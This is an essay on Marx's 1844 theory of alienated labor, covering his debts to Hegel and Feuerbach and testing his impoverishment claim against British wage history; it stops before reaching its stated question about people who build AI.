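# Marx's 1844 account of alienated labor, and whether it describes humans building AI

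## What Marx wrote in 1844 and the terms he used

Karl Marx, then a young German philosopher and journalist in Paris, developed a theory of alienated labor in the *Economic & Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, a set of unfinished notebooks published in 1932. Marx argued that under private property, the things workers make come to face them as an alien power. Workers put their effort and skill into a product, someone else owns it, and the growing stock of such products gives its owners more command over the people who made it. He compared this with religion, in which, as Ludwig Feuerbach had argued, people credit a God with their own powers. Whether the theory describes people who build and use artificial intelligence depends a good deal on what Marx meant by a few terms, most of which he took from economists and the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

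### Marx in Paris and the notebooks

Marx was 25 when he reached Paris in October 1843. He had written a dissertation on ancient philosophy with the radical theologian Bruno Bauer as his mentor, and had hoped for a university post. *Moments of Motion* (Barbour 2022) recounts that this hope ended in 1842, when a committee of theologians judged Bauer's work atheist and took away his license to teach. Marx turned to journalism, but the Prussian authorities suppressed his newspaper in March 1843. He moved to Paris to start a journal with Arnold Ruge, another exile, but it lasted only one issue.

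That single issue carried an essay on economics by Friedrich Engels, later Marx's lifelong collaborator, which helped lead Marx to study a subject he barely knew. He read Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Jean-Baptiste Say and James Mill, taking the British economists in French translation. The Marx scholar Marcello Musto, in *Marx in Paris* (2009), counts nine surviving notebooks from this reading, with more than 200 pages of excerpts and comments. Between spring and August 1844, Marx also wrote the three manuscripts that later editors gathered under one title.

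Marx's 1844 manuscripts are incomplete. According to the editorial notes in Progress Publishers' *Marx's Economic & Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, the first manuscript has 27 pages, most of them ruled into three columns for wages, profit and rent. On page 22, Marx began writing across the columns. Those last six pages, which editors later headed "Estranged Labour", contain the core of his theory of alienation. They break off just after Marx promises to look more closely at the non-worker, the person who ends up with the product. Only the last four pages of the second manuscript survive. The third has 41 pages on communism, money and Hegel, with a draft preface near the end.

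Marx intended to publish a work along these lines. In February 1845 he signed a contract with a Darmstadt publisher, Carl Leske, for a critique of politics and political economy, but Leske became afraid of dealing with such a revolutionary author, and the contract lapsed in 1846. The manuscripts remained unknown until long after Marx's death. *The Myth of the ‘Young Marx’* (Musto, 2015) traces their publication. Parts of the third manuscript came out in Russian in 1927, and two rival German editions followed in 1932. One omitted the first manuscript, which contains "Estranged Labour". The other, from Moscow, included all three manuscripts but moved the preface to the front, which made the drafts look like a planned book. No edition reproduced the pages as Marx had left them until 1982.

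The historian Jürgen Rojahn, whom Barbour quotes, doubts that the manuscripts count as a work at all. But readers have often treated them as a finished system, and this started the long dispute over whether the "young Marx" agrees with the later Marx of *Capital*. It is safer to assume that Marx was still trying out his terms. Where a step in the argument seems to be missing, he may not have written it yet.

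### What Marx took from the economists

"Political economy" was the usual name for the study of how a society produces wealth and divides it into wages, profit and rent. Marx's German word for it, *Nationalökonomie*, covers both the theory and the economic system, so when he attacks "political economy" he is sometimes criticizing Smith and Ricardo and sometimes the system they described.

Marx begins by arguing that workers and employers fight over wages, and that employers usually win because they can hold out longer without workers than workers can without an employer. Employers can also band together freely, which the law forbids workers to do. The ordinary wage therefore settles near the least that will keep a worker alive and able to raise children. Since employers' demand for workers determines how many can survive, Marx concludes that the worker has become a commodity and is lucky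 to find a buyer.

Marx took from the same economists the idea that capital is accumulated labor, meaning the tools, materials and money that past work has left behind. Workers who depend on an employer's capital therefore depend on the results of earlier work, including their own, which now belong to the employer. Competition makes this dependence worse because large capitalists ruin small ones, who then have to look for work themselves, leaving more applicants for fewer employers.

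Marx tests the argument on the case most favorable to workers, a society that is growing richer. He grants that wages may rise there, but argues that the rise brings overwork and that the division of labor confines each worker to a narrow, machine-like task, which an actual machine can then compete to do. He calls his results "wholly empirical", but his evidence came mainly from books he had been reading for a few months, and his forecast of wages close to bare subsistence is only as good as the reasoning behind it. The theory of alienation does not depend on that forecast. In *Estranged Labour*, Marx dismisses even a forced increase in wages as "better payment for the slave", because a better-paid worker would still have no say over the work or its product.

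Marx's main complaint against the economists is that they take private property as given and never explain it, much as a theologian who explains evil by the fall of man assumes what needs explaining. By private property, Marx means ownership of the materials, tools and products of labor by people other than the workers, not personal belongings such as a coat or kitchen table. He accepts the economists' description of the worker's situation, asks what sort of labor could produce it, and answers that it is alienated labor.

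### What "alienation" means

Before Marx, "alienation" could refer to a person's distance from God, to madness, or to the sale of property. Immanuel Kant used it in the last sense, defining it as the transfer of one's property to someone else (quoted in Mészáros, 1970, *Origins of the Concept of Alienation*). The most useful definition of the philosophical sense comes from David Leopold's entry *Alienation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which proposes that alienation is a problematic separation of a subject and an object that belong together.

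The subject is a self, either one person or a group such as the citizens of a country. The object may be a thing, an institution, other people, or the subject's own self. Separation between them counts as alienation only if the two belong together. Leopold imagines a Spanish architect who learns that she has no interest in the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue. Nothing is wrong with that, but something would be wrong if she stopped caring about buildings after a lifetime of caring about little else, because she and her vocation had belonged together.

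Whether something counts as alienation depends mostly on which things "belong together", and people can disagree about that. Suppose a society rewards everyone for looking after themselves. Two observers can agree on the facts, but only the one who thinks cooperation is part of human nature will find alienation there. Anyone who uses the concept therefore needs to explain what belongs with whom, and why. Marx bases his account on the view that human beings can make things freely and consciously.

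### Being alienated and feeling alienated

Leopold separates objective alienation, which exists whether or not anyone feels it, from subjective alienation, the feeling of being estranged. He does so because a person can be cut off from something without minding, or feel cut off when nothing is missing. In his view, someone who feels alienated really is subjectively alienated, and this is no lesser kind of alienation. If the two kinds can occur independently, four combinations are possible.

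| Subjective alienation | Objective alienation | A society that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Capitalist society, as Marx usually described it |
| Absent | Present | Herbert Marcuse's picture of rich capitalist countries in the 1960s, where people are content with stunted lives |
| Present | Absent | Modern society, as Hegel described it |
| Absent | Absent | The society that Hegel and Marx both hoped for |

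Hegel thought that the modern family, economy and state already gave people a home in which they could realize themselves, but that many people had failed to see this and needed to change their understanding. Marx thought that the institutions themselves stunted people, so understanding them better would not be enough. He generally expected alienated people to feel alienated, but he noticed exceptions. In *The Holy Family*, which he published with Engels in 1845, capitalists also lead alienated lives, yet they feel at ease and even strengthened.

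The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A survey in which workers report that they enjoy their jobs is direct evidence about subjective alienation. It does not settle whether they are objectively alienated, because Marx's claim concerns what people are able to do and become. Such a survey therefore cannot easily refute the claim, but anyone who asserts objective alienation despite what workers report has to defend the standard by which those workers are missing something.

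### Putting labor into a thing

Marx uses two German words for alienation. *Entfremdung* contains *fremd*, "alien" or "foreign", and translators usually render it as "estrangement". *Entäusserung* means putting something outside oneself or giving it up, and Hegel used it for the transfer of property. Translators usually render it as "alienation", partly because Marx himself later chose that word for it, as Progress Publishers notes. The difference sometimes matters, since a person can give something up without becoming a stranger to it. In the manuscripts, though, Marx often uses the two words side by side as near-equivalents.

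A third word, *Vergegenständlichung*, refers to a different idea, turning into an object. The English term is "objectification", which here has nothing to do with the modern complaint that someone treats a person as a thing. Objectification happens in all production, because people put labor into something that then exists outside them.

A potter digs her own clay, shapes a bowl, fires it and eats from it for years. Her skill and her plan now exist in a thing apart from her, which may break or outlast her. She has objectified her labor, but she has lost nothing that belongs with her. If she then takes a job in a workshop where the owner supplies the clay, wheel and kiln and keeps every bowl, her hands may move exactly as they did before. But the bowls add to the owner's capital, which lets the owner set the terms of her work the following week. Under conditions like these, Marx writes, objectification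 appears "as loss of the object and bondage to it".

The first potter's work shows only that objectification can occur without alienation; it doesn't yet meet Marx's ideal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Leopold takes fully unalienated work to require four things: people choose it freely, it develops their powers, they do it to meet the needs of others, and those others appreciate it. The potter makes a bowl for her own table, so she meets the first two conditions at most.

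### Marx's quarrel with Hegel

Marx insisted on this distinction because he thought Hegel had missed it. In the *Phenomenology* of 1807, Hegel describes mind, or "spirit", as developing by externalizing itself in a world of objects and institutions, taking that world for something foreign, and finally recognizing it as its own work. Citizens, for example, first meet the state as an outside force and later see its institutions as expressions of their own will. Hegel gives externalization "not merely negative, but positive significance", in the words of an older English translation titled *The Phenomenology of Mind*, because spirit comes to know itself through what it has put outside itself.

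Marx admired much of Hegel's account. In the third manuscript, he credits Hegel with grasping that human beings make themselves what they are through their own labor. But in *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy in General*, he complains that Hegel recognizes only mental labor, so the return from alienation happens only in thought. A philosopher may come to see wealth or state power as a human creation, but this doesn't change either one.

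Marx's deeper objection is to Hegel's treatment of objects as such. On Marx's reading, Hegel equates the human being with self-consciousness. To a pure consciousness, anything outside it is foreign simply because it is an object, so curing alienation would mean doing away with objects altogether. Marx answers that living creatures depend on things outside themselves. A hungry person needs food, for example, and nobody would call that need a defect in the person's relation to the world. The fault can lie in people's particular relation to the things they make, which Marx thought a change in social conditions could put right.

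Some later philosophers sided with Hegel. *Revisiting Marx's Concept of Alienation*, by Musto, quotes the French Hegel scholar Jean Hyppolite, who argued in 1955 that objectification and alienation are inseparable. In his view, people discover who they are only through the things they build and through other people, who may disown them, so every discovery involves some loss of self. If Hyppolite is right, even the potter who keeps her bowl is a little alienated from it, and no change of ownership would end that alienation. Leopold's definition favors Marx here, because it counts a separation as alienation only when it damages a bond that ought to hold. Marx could grant that the potter's bowl may crack or that her neighbors may laugh at it, and still say that the workshop adds a different kind of harm, because someone else takes the bowl and uses the proceeds to direct her work.

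## Feuerbach: how human powers become a God who rules

The workshop owner takes the potter's bowls openly, and both know who made them. Ludwig Feuerbach thought that people suffer a similar loss in religion, though no one takes anything from them. They credit an imagined being with their own best powers, forget that these powers are human, and then obey that being. Marx built much of his 1844 argument on this pattern, so the objections to Feuerbach bear on Marx too.

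Feuerbach (1804–1872) studied theology in Heidelberg before moving to Berlin, where he attended nearly all of Hegel's lectures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Andreas Feuerbach*, he ruined his chances of a university career in 1830 with an anonymous book that included rude verses about the Pietists, a devout Protestant movement. He then lived for decades in the remote village of Bruckberg, partly on his wife's share in a porcelain factory. *The Essence of Christianity* (1841) made him briefly famous. Engels later recalled that "we all became at once Feuerbachians". Feuerbach declined Marx's invitation to write for the Paris journal.

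### From the human species to God

Feuerbach begins by observing that humans have religion and animals do not, and he looks for the cause in how their consciousness differs. Animals are aware of themselves as individuals, but humans can also think about what it is to be human, which Feuerbach calls consciousness of the species. The philosopher Jon Stewart (2021), in *Feuerbach’s Conception of Theology or Philosophy of Religion as Anthropology*, illustrates this with shame. People who are alone can feel ashamed at the thought of someone watching them, because they can take the viewpoint of a person who isn't there. Feuerbach thinks the same ability lets them picture a God who sees them.

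People who can think about their species can also compare themselves with it. A man reproaches himself for cowardice only because he knows that others are brave. If all humans were cowards by nature, he would not notice the fault or would not mind it. Feuerbach infers that the limits of an individual are not the limits of the species. That is reasonable for courage or generosity, which some people have, but it doesn't show that humanity has any unlimited power, since even brave people are sometimes afraid and all of them die. People have to imagine unlimited powers. *Feuerbach’s Anthropomorphic Critique of Kant’s Theism* (Lou Matz, 2025) explains that people become aware of what their species can do and where it falls short, and can then imagine the same powers made perfect.

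Feuerbach argues that people do not feel fully in charge of their own reason, will and love. When someone abandons a plan out of conscience, or falls in love against their better judgment, the power that moves them can seem to come from outside. Believers combine these powers, imagine them without any individual's limits, and attribute them to a separate person. In the Marxists Internet Archive's *Essence of Christianity*, which uses Zawar Hanfi's translation of the introduction, Feuerbach defines God as "the being of man abstracted from the limits of the individual man", whom people then worship as someone else. As support, he points out that different peoples gave their gods the qualities they admired. Homer's Greeks admired physical strength, and Zeus was their strongest god. The ancient Germans admired the virtues of the warrior, and their highest god was Odin, a god of war. Feuerbach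 adds that if a bird had a religion, it would worship something with wings.

English-speaking writers usually call this step projection. Feuerbach's verb, *vergegenständlichen*, literally means "to make into an object", as Stewart notes, and Marx's word for objectification comes from it. The believer puts something of himself into an object, as a potter does with a bowl, but unlike the potter he doesn't know that he made it and thinks God existed before him.

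Feuerbach thinks this mistake about where certain powers belong harms believers, because they keep God distinct from themselves by denying in themselves what they affirm in God. If God alone is good, they must be wicked, and if God reveals all truth, they must distrust their own reason. "In order to enrich God, man must become poor," Feuerbach writes, and Marx would reuse the form of this sentence for workers and their products. Feuerbach's clearest example is monks, who gave up sexual love and devoted themselves to the Virgin Mary, an ideal woman who made it easier for them to live without real women.

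Finally, believers come to see themselves as the objects of God's attention, watched and judged by a God who wants them to be good. Because they have attributed goodness to God, they take their own urge to do good for a prompting from him, and they experience their own aims as his commands.

Christians have disputed the idea that humans become poor by enriching God. First Things' *Feuerbach's inversion* (2006) briefly replies that Feuerbach had turned the gospel upside down, since Paul preached a God who became poor to make humans rich. Feuerbach had partly granted this in the same introduction, where he says that believers who humble themselves get everything back, because the God they exalt is deeply concerned with their salvation. He compares religion to the circulation of the blood, which leaves the heart and returns to it. Believers therefore recover their worth, but as a gift from someone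 else.

### Compassion as an example

People know compassion from suffering along with someone else. A timeless, unchanging God could not suffer, so he could not pity anyone. Yet Christians believe that God pitied humanity so deeply that he became a man. Feuerbach's *Essence of Christianity* calls this doctrine, the Incarnation, "a tear of the divine compassion" and argues that God must have had human feelings before he took on a human body. Feuerbach finds the same assumption in every prayer, since a person who prays in distress expects a listener who can share that distress. He concludes that God's love "is only human love made objective".

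Believers experience this love as coming from outside themselves. In the next chapter of *The Essence of Christianity*, Feuerbach writes that whatever comes from the heart "seems to it given from without". Believers therefore say that they love because God first loved them. They lose credit for their love, but not necessarily the ability to love. Feuerbach describes belief in God's love as awakening love in the believer, who may well end up kinder. The monk's vow is much better evidence for the claim that man becomes poor.

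Compassion can also become a reason for obedience. If love is only one attribute of God, then God is also a power that could act without love. Feuerbach thinks that belief in such a power led to religious fanaticism and the killing of heretics. He also suggests that some Christians crucified themselves because they always had a suffering God in mind. He argues that since God gave up his divinity out of love, people should give up God out of love and keep the compassion.

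### Four conditions, and fetishism

Feuerbach's theory can be summarized as four conditions, though he didn't present it as a list. The conditions can be applied to a state, a market or an AI system as well as to a God.

| Condition | What it requires | The compassionate God |
|---|---|---|
| Human origin | People made the thing, or it consists of their own powers | God's compassion is human compassion without its limits |
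| Apparent independence | The thing seems to exist and act apart from its makers | Believers feel that love reaches them from outside |
| Loss to the maker | The makers give up, or stop counting as theirs, something that belongs with them | Believers credit God with their own kindness |
| Rule over the maker | The thing governs what its makers do | Believers obey God's commands and may persecute others in his name |

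A creation can meet some of these conditions but not others. The bowl that the potter keeps for her own table meets only the first. A novelist may feel that a character acts independently of her, which adds something like the second, but the character doesn't deprive her of anything or control her life.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leopold uses "fetishism" for cases in which people no longer control things they have made, and those things seem to exist independently and now dominate them. His main example is Feuerbach's God. He also mentions the way people talk about "market forces", as if nobody had a hand in prices. Feuerbach's God is also a case of alienation, largely because believers are cut off from powers that belong with them, but Leopold's definition of fetishism doesn't require this kind of loss.

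Fetishism is only one form of alienation, as Leopold shows with the example of nature. Modern people may be alienated from the natural world if they see themselves as cut off from it. But people didn't create nature, so it cannot have escaped their control, and they dominate it more than it dominates them. Someone can therefore be alienated from a thing that meets neither the first condition nor the fourth. A creation that fails the four-part test may likewise still be involved in another kind of alienation.

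### Whether a projected God could exist

Even if Feuerbach is right about where the idea of God comes from, it doesn't follow that there is no God. A lonely child may believe a friend is at the door only because she wants one there, but she could still be right.

Before Feuerbach, as Matz explains, Kant held that human reason makes the idea of God for itself, partly from a need to see nature as an ordered whole and partly from a need to believe that virtue will be rewarded. But Kant left open whether a God exists beyond anything humans can experience. Feuerbach rejected that possibility. People know a thing only by its qualities, he argued, and a God without qualities would be no different from nothing. If wisdom, love and personality are human qualities, then the being supposed to have them is a human invention too. He also rejected the idea that God in himself might differ from how he appears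 to humans, because nobody can step outside the human way of thinking to compare the two.

Matz finds this criticism of Kant compelling, although he thinks Feuerbach overlooked Kant's argument about the reward of virtue. But the criticism proves less than Feuerbach wanted, as his own example of the bird suggests. A bird that could imagine nothing cleverer than a bird would be wrong to conclude that nothing cleverer exists, and people may be in the same position. If Feuerbach's psychology is right, it explains why people would believe in God whether or not there is one, so the belief's popularity is weak evidence for it, though this falls far short of showing that the belief is false.

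This doubt affects the first of the four conditions. If God exists, believers have made only their picture of God. The difficulty doesn't arise with a bowl or a machine, because everyone agrees that people made it.

Feuerbach insisted that he was saving religion by revealing what it was really about. Stewart doubts that he meant this, since a pious Christian would hardly pray to a projection. Stewart sides with Engels, who remarked that if religion could exist without its God, alchemy could exist without the philosopher's stone. If they are right, anyone who accepts Feuerbach's theory stops being a believer in the ordinary sense, and God's rule over that person would presumably end too.

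### How an unreal being can rule

In 1845, Feuerbach offered an explanation of how a God he considered imaginary could rule people. A king's majesty, he writes in *"The Essence Of Christianity" in Relation to "The Ego And Its Own"*, an anonymous review of a book by his critic Max Stirner, depends solely on people's belief that the king is an entirely different sort of being from themselves. The majesty vanishes when they see him as a man like any other, and Feuerbach thinks the same is true of God. On this account, believers actually obey an imaginary ruler, keeping vows and punishing one another for breaking them because they think God requires it.

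This solves the puzzle, but it makes kings sound too easy to get rid of. A single subject who stops believing in the king still has to deal with soldiers who believe in him. Likewise, an unbeliever in a devout town lives among neighbors and courts that can enforce the rules of a God he considers imaginary. Many people have to change their minds to end that kind of rule, including those who enforce it.

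### Stirner's charge that "Man" is the new master

Stirner, a German philosopher who defended egoism, thought Feuerbach had only given the master a new name. In *The Ego and His Own*, he writes that "God has had to give place, yet not to us, but to—Man." Feuerbach tells people that God is really their own essence. Stirner replies that this essence is a general idea, "Man", which no individual fully matches, so everyone is again split into an essential self and an unessential one.

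Stirner thought the new master would be harder to escape. Feuerbach wants to replace "God is love" with "love is divine". People can reject the first by giving up God, but if they reject the second, they count as loveless egoists and therefore as less than truly human. Stirner points to people who have dropped Christianity but still hold monogamy sacred and want the state to punish bigamists.

Feuerbach replies in his review that qualities such as love lose their divine rank when people recognize them as human, just as a king becomes ordinary when his subjects see him as a man. He also replies that "the species" means other people, whose limits differ from one's own, and not an abstraction above individuals. A lame man, for example, relies on someone else's legs, and the helper stands "over" him only in being able to do what the lame man would do himself if he could.

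The second reply answers the charge that the species is a ghost. But in *The Essence of Christianity*, Feuerbach also writes that anyone with an aim "has a law over him", and he considers aimlessness the greatest unhappiness, so he wants people to remain under some standard. Leopold's definition of alienation gives him a way to defend this, because being ruled counts as alienation only if it involves a harmful separation. A runner who keeps to her own training plan is under a rule, but the rule doesn't separate her from anything that belongs with her. Stirner's objection has more force against an ideal of humanity that people are not allowed to question. It can also be raised against Marx, who judged societies by an ideal of free and conscious work.

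### Marx's fourth thesis and the products of the hand

Marx had a different complaint, which he wrote down in Brussels in April 1845 in the eleven notes known as *Theses on Feuerbach*. He didn't intend to publish them, and Engels brought them out only in 1888, with what the philosopher Ernst Bloch describes as slight changes of style. In the fourth note, Marx accepts that Feuerbach had traced the religious world back to its earthly basis, but asks why people should set up a second world in the clouds at all. He answers that their earthly life must contain "cleavages and self-contradictions", which people need both to understand and to remove in practice. Once they discover that the holy family is a copy of the earthly one, he writes, they must do away with the earthly family too. Engels's edited version, in the Marxists Internet Archive, includes the blunter remark that Feuerbach fails to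 see that the chief thing still remains to be done.

A woman might pray to a loving father in heaven because nobody on earth protects her from hunger. Feuerbach might persuade her that this father is made of human love. She would still be hungry, and she might soon find another belief to comfort her. If Marx is right, such beliefs will last until people change the conditions that make them attractive.

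Marx gives no evidence for this in his brief note, and Feuerbach had not ignored human need. Matz reports that Feuerbach called God "the echo of our cry of anguish". Feuerbach traces that anguish mainly to wants that all humans share, such as the wish for rescue from the forces of nature, while Marx traces it to the divisions of a particular society. In his sixth thesis, Marx treats the human essence itself as a matter of social relations. If illness and death are enough to make people pray, religion could survive any revolution. If Marx is right, it should weaken as social conflict and insecurity decline, a prediction that can be checked against historical evidence.

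Whether or not Feuerbach is right about religion, Marx's point is stronger when he applies it to the products of labor. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), in a sentence Leopold quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx writes that in religion man is "governed by the products of his own brain" and in capitalist production "by the products of his own hand". A believer who decides that God is a projection may be able to stop praying that day. The potter may correctly conclude that her employer's capital is only the result of past labor, some of it her own, but she will still have to go to work in the morning because the employer owns the kiln.

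## The product and the work as alien to the worker

The employer has power over the potter because he owns the kiln, whatever she believes about where his capital came from. Marx thought workers increase this power by doing their jobs, and he tries to explain how in "Estranged Labour". He describes four forms of alienation there, and the first two concern the things workers make and the activity of making them.

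### Three claims about the product

Marx begins with what he calls an "actual economic fact", that workers grow poorer as they produce more wealth. He takes this to mean that the product confronts its producer as something alien and as an independent power. He then moves back and forth between three claims, about ownership, power and poverty.

Marx makes three claims about the product, concerning ownership, power and impoverishment. First, the product doesn't belong to the worker. A weaver in a mill, for example, never owns the cloth she weaves. Marx's opponents would agree, since this is how wage labor works. Second, the owner turns the products into capital and so gains command over the worker, who "falls under the sway of his product, capital". Third, the more workers make, the less they keep for themselves.

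One of these claims can be true when another is false. A tailor who mends a neighbor's coat doesn't own it, but the neighbor gains no say over what the tailor does next week. A miner whose pay rises every year may still have to take more and more orders from the mine's owner.

Marx's economic fact is a version of the impoverishment claim, and he treats it as a sign of the other two. Bárzana (2026) defends this step in *The Shape of Estrangement in Marx's 1844 Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts*, arguing that workers as a mass could lose what they make year after year, without anyone committing theft, only if the product was never theirs. That inference is reasonable, but rising wages wouldn't show that the other two claims are false, because workers still wouldn't own the product and the owner might still have power over them.

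### How far the comparison with religion goes

Marx supports his claim that labor impoverishes the worker with a comparison to religion: "The more man puts into God, the less he retains in himself." He writes that workers likewise put their lives into an object, and their lives then belong to it. In Feuerbach's account of religion, the loss follows directly from crediting God with human goodness.

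The comparison fits a worker's time and product better than her skill and income. A weaver can't spend the same hour on the mill's cloth and on something else, and cloth that belongs to the mill can't also belong to her. But she doesn't use up her skill by exercising it, and she usually weaves better after a year at the loom. Wages don't have to fall as output grows either, since a larger output can leave more for both the worker and the owner. To show that labor reduces a worker's skill or income, Marx needs evidence about actual work and wages.

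He also describes losses other than income. He writes that the worker's "inner world" becomes poorer and that "the better formed his product, the more deformed becomes the worker". In his account, labor produces palaces for the rich and hovels for the workers, and machines push some workers back into crude tasks and turn the rest into machines. Wage figures can't show whether people lose abilities in this way.

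### Depending on the owner for work and for food

Marx has a better argument for the claim about power. He points out that workers need the outside world both for materials to work on and for the food, clothes and shelter that keep them alive. A peasant with her own field gets both from it. But as workers turn more of nature into things that other people own, they lose direct access to both. They then depend on an owner for work and for the wages they live on.

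Marx says that the worker becomes "a servant of his object" because he depends on it for both work and the means of subsistence. He describes this dependence as circular, since people can stay alive only by being workers and can be workers only by staying alive. A weaver whose mill closes loses both her work and her means of buying food. Marx adds that work itself becomes something the worker can get only "with the greatest effort and with the most irregular interruptions".

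The argument depends on workers having nothing else to live on. Marx thought he could assume this because he had already described a society splitting into property owners and propertyless workers, but it isn't true everywhere. A weaver with savings or a family farm could turn down bad terms, so the mill owner would have less power over her even though he still owned the cloth. Unemployment pay has a similar effect because it lets people eat without working, though it doesn't give them the means of production. The employer's power over workers therefore varies, while he owns the product under every ordinary wage contract.

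### An example with looms

The numbers in this example are not Marx's, and they leave out the cost of yarn and repairs. A mill produces cloth worth 100 in a year and pays its weavers 50. The owner keeps the other 50, spends 20 on himself and puts 30 into new looms. The next year, with the same weavers and prices, output rises to 140 and wages to 55.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 140 |
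| Wages | 50 | 55 |
| Owner's income | 50 | 85 |
| Wages as a share of output | 50% | 39% |

The weavers can buy 10% more than before, but their share of the output has fallen from 50% to 39%. The owner has bought new looms with money from selling the cloth they wove, and he decides how many looms each weaver minds, how fast the looms run and who gets to work on them. In *Wages of Labour*, from the same notebook, Marx argues that a rise in wages "presupposes and entails the accumulation of capital" and so makes the product ever more alien to the worker.

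A larger raise would not change who owns the looms. If wages had risen to 77, the weavers would have received 55% of the output, gaining relative to the owner as well as to their own earlier wages, but he would still set the terms of their work. A big enough raise might let them save and buy their own looms, which would weaken his position. Marx doubted that many could do this. When the British politician Lord Brougham urged workers to become capitalists, Marx copied out a reply that millions could barely earn a living, and only through work that crippled them.

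The example also shows that "his product, capital" is a loose phrase. The weavers made the cloth, but other workers made the looms, so none of the weavers works under the power of something she made herself. Marx's claim makes better sense for workers taken together, because they make both the cloth that brings in the money and the machines that the money buys.

The owner sets the terms of work whether or not he deserves the gain. An economist might argue that he earned the extra output by investing 30 that he could have spent on himself, and Marx would answer that the 30 came from the weavers' cloth.

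Marx knew that workers could become relatively poorer even as absolute poverty shrank. He copied a passage from the German writer Wilhelm Schulz, who argues that this can happen because people's needs grow along with total production. In a remote Arctic community where everyone lives on fish, nobody is poor, since all have the same needs. But if a country's output per head grows by a third in ten years and a worker's income stays the same, Schulz writes, that worker "has become poorer by a third". The exact figure is a quarter, because an income that once equaled the average would now be three quarters of it.

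### Wages in industrial Britain

Marx presented his economic fact as true of the society around him, and Britain was the leading example of industrial growth. Schulz reported that English cotton workers' hours rose to between twelve and sixteen a day over about 25 years, just as labor-saving machines were coming in. British wage history is therefore a fair test of the impoverishment claim, at least for income.

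In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares growth in output per worker with growth in the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In the two generations before Marx wrote, output grew almost four times as much as wages. Allen finds that real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. The rate of profit roughly doubled during the first half of the century, while labor's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Allen named this period after Engels, who described it in an 1845 book. But wages began to catch up around the time the book appeared, and by 1900 labor's share was back to about 60%.

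Allen's explanation of the change makes accumulation look less threatening than Marx did. New inventions raised the demand for capital, both for machinery and for the housing and other construction that growing cities needed, and this pushed up profits. Since workers on average saved nothing, the money for investment had to come from capitalists and landowners, who saved part of their growing income. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and rising productivity then raised wages too. In the loom example, the 30 that the owner spends increases his power over the weavers. On Allen's account, the same kind of spending, repeated across the country for decades, eventually made workers much better off. Both can be true, because workers' incomes can rise even as owners gain more power over them.

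Later research has made the early decades look milder. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer estimates of national output and finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%, while the buying power of earnings rose by 27.1%. He also finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed, going from 61% to 59%. The share going to profits grew much larger, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents.

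Crafts uses prices to explain how workers' buying power could lag behind output without their share of it shrinking. Cotton cloth and other exports became cheaper faster than the things workers bought. Employers therefore paid out about the same share of what they produced, but that money bought less than it would have if all prices had fallen equally.

Other estimates of buying power are mixed. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year instead of by the day and concluded that earlier series put incomes in this period too low. Charles Feinstein, whose summary appears in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, a very small gain for some 70 years of industrial growth.

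Economists also disagree about why wages stood still. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes it to rapid population growth. When more people work the same amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output, which pushes wages down. On this explanation, pay lagged because there were so many workers, not because capital took most of the gains from new technology. The pause in wages also disappears when Allen runs his own model without population growth. But he notes that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose, so population growth can't be the whole cause.

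Schulz had warned that national averages can hide much misery. He imagined a country where a thousand skilled workers earn seven times as much as fifty years earlier, while a million others earn the same as before. Averaging the two groups without weighting them by size gives a fourfold rise in wages.

Britain's handloom weavers fit only part of Marx's account. According to Crafts, their weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because machine spinning at first helped them. After the power loom arrived, their wage fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Marx had described this kind of competition from machines. But he also claimed that workers become poorer the more they produce, and the weavers became poor because other people's machines undercut them, not because of their own output.

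As British workers produced more, their average earnings rose slightly before the 1840s and a great deal afterward. Marx's claim that workers become poorer as they produce more is therefore false for Britain as a whole if it refers to absolute income. Allen's figures support a relative version of the claim for a few decades, while Crafts's estimates of labor's share hardly support it at all. Neither result refutes Marx's claims about ownership and power, since a mill worker in 1900 had a far better wage than her grandmother but still worked on someone else's machines.

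### From the product to the work itself

Marx next turns from the product to the work. He argues that workers could not face their own product as strangers unless they were already becoming estranged from themselves while making it. The product, he writes, is only "the summary of the activity", so if the product is alien to the worker, the work must be too.

Stated this briefly, the argument has a gap. If a potter makes a bowl in her own time from her own clay and a thief takes it, she loses the product, but nothing was wrong with the way she made it. Marx needs to explain why losing the product in wage labor is different from losing it to a thief.

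Bárzana gives the example of a carpenter. If she owns the oak and the tools, she will own the table too, and it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully take it from her. If they belong to someone else, that person can claim the table without argument. But he lets her use them only because she has sold him her working hours and will spend them as he directs. For the table to be lawfully his from the start, both the wood and her activity must have been his while she worked.

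This fits a furniture factory well, but it isn't true of everyone who works with other people's materials. A volunteer who sews quilts from a charity's cloth never owns the quilts, but she hasn't sold anyone her time, she can stop when she likes, and she came because she wanted somebody to have a quilt. Marx's inference therefore depends on the conditions he has already described, in which people without property have to work for owners to survive.

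### What "external" and "forced" mean

Marx calls alienated work "external" to the worker in several senses. The work doesn't belong to the worker's "intrinsic nature", so workers deny themselves in it instead of affirming themselves. They feel at home only when they aren't working. They work to satisfy needs that lie outside the work. The work belongs to somebody else, and so do the workers while they are doing it. Marx adds that such people feel free only in eating, drinking and having children, or at most in decorating their homes and dressing up.

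Marx here makes a second comparison with religion. In Feuerbach's account, believers mistake the promptings of their own hearts for God's commands. Marx says that workers' own activity similarly comes to operate on them as if it were someone else's. A weaver uses her own hands and attention, but another person plans what she does with them all day.

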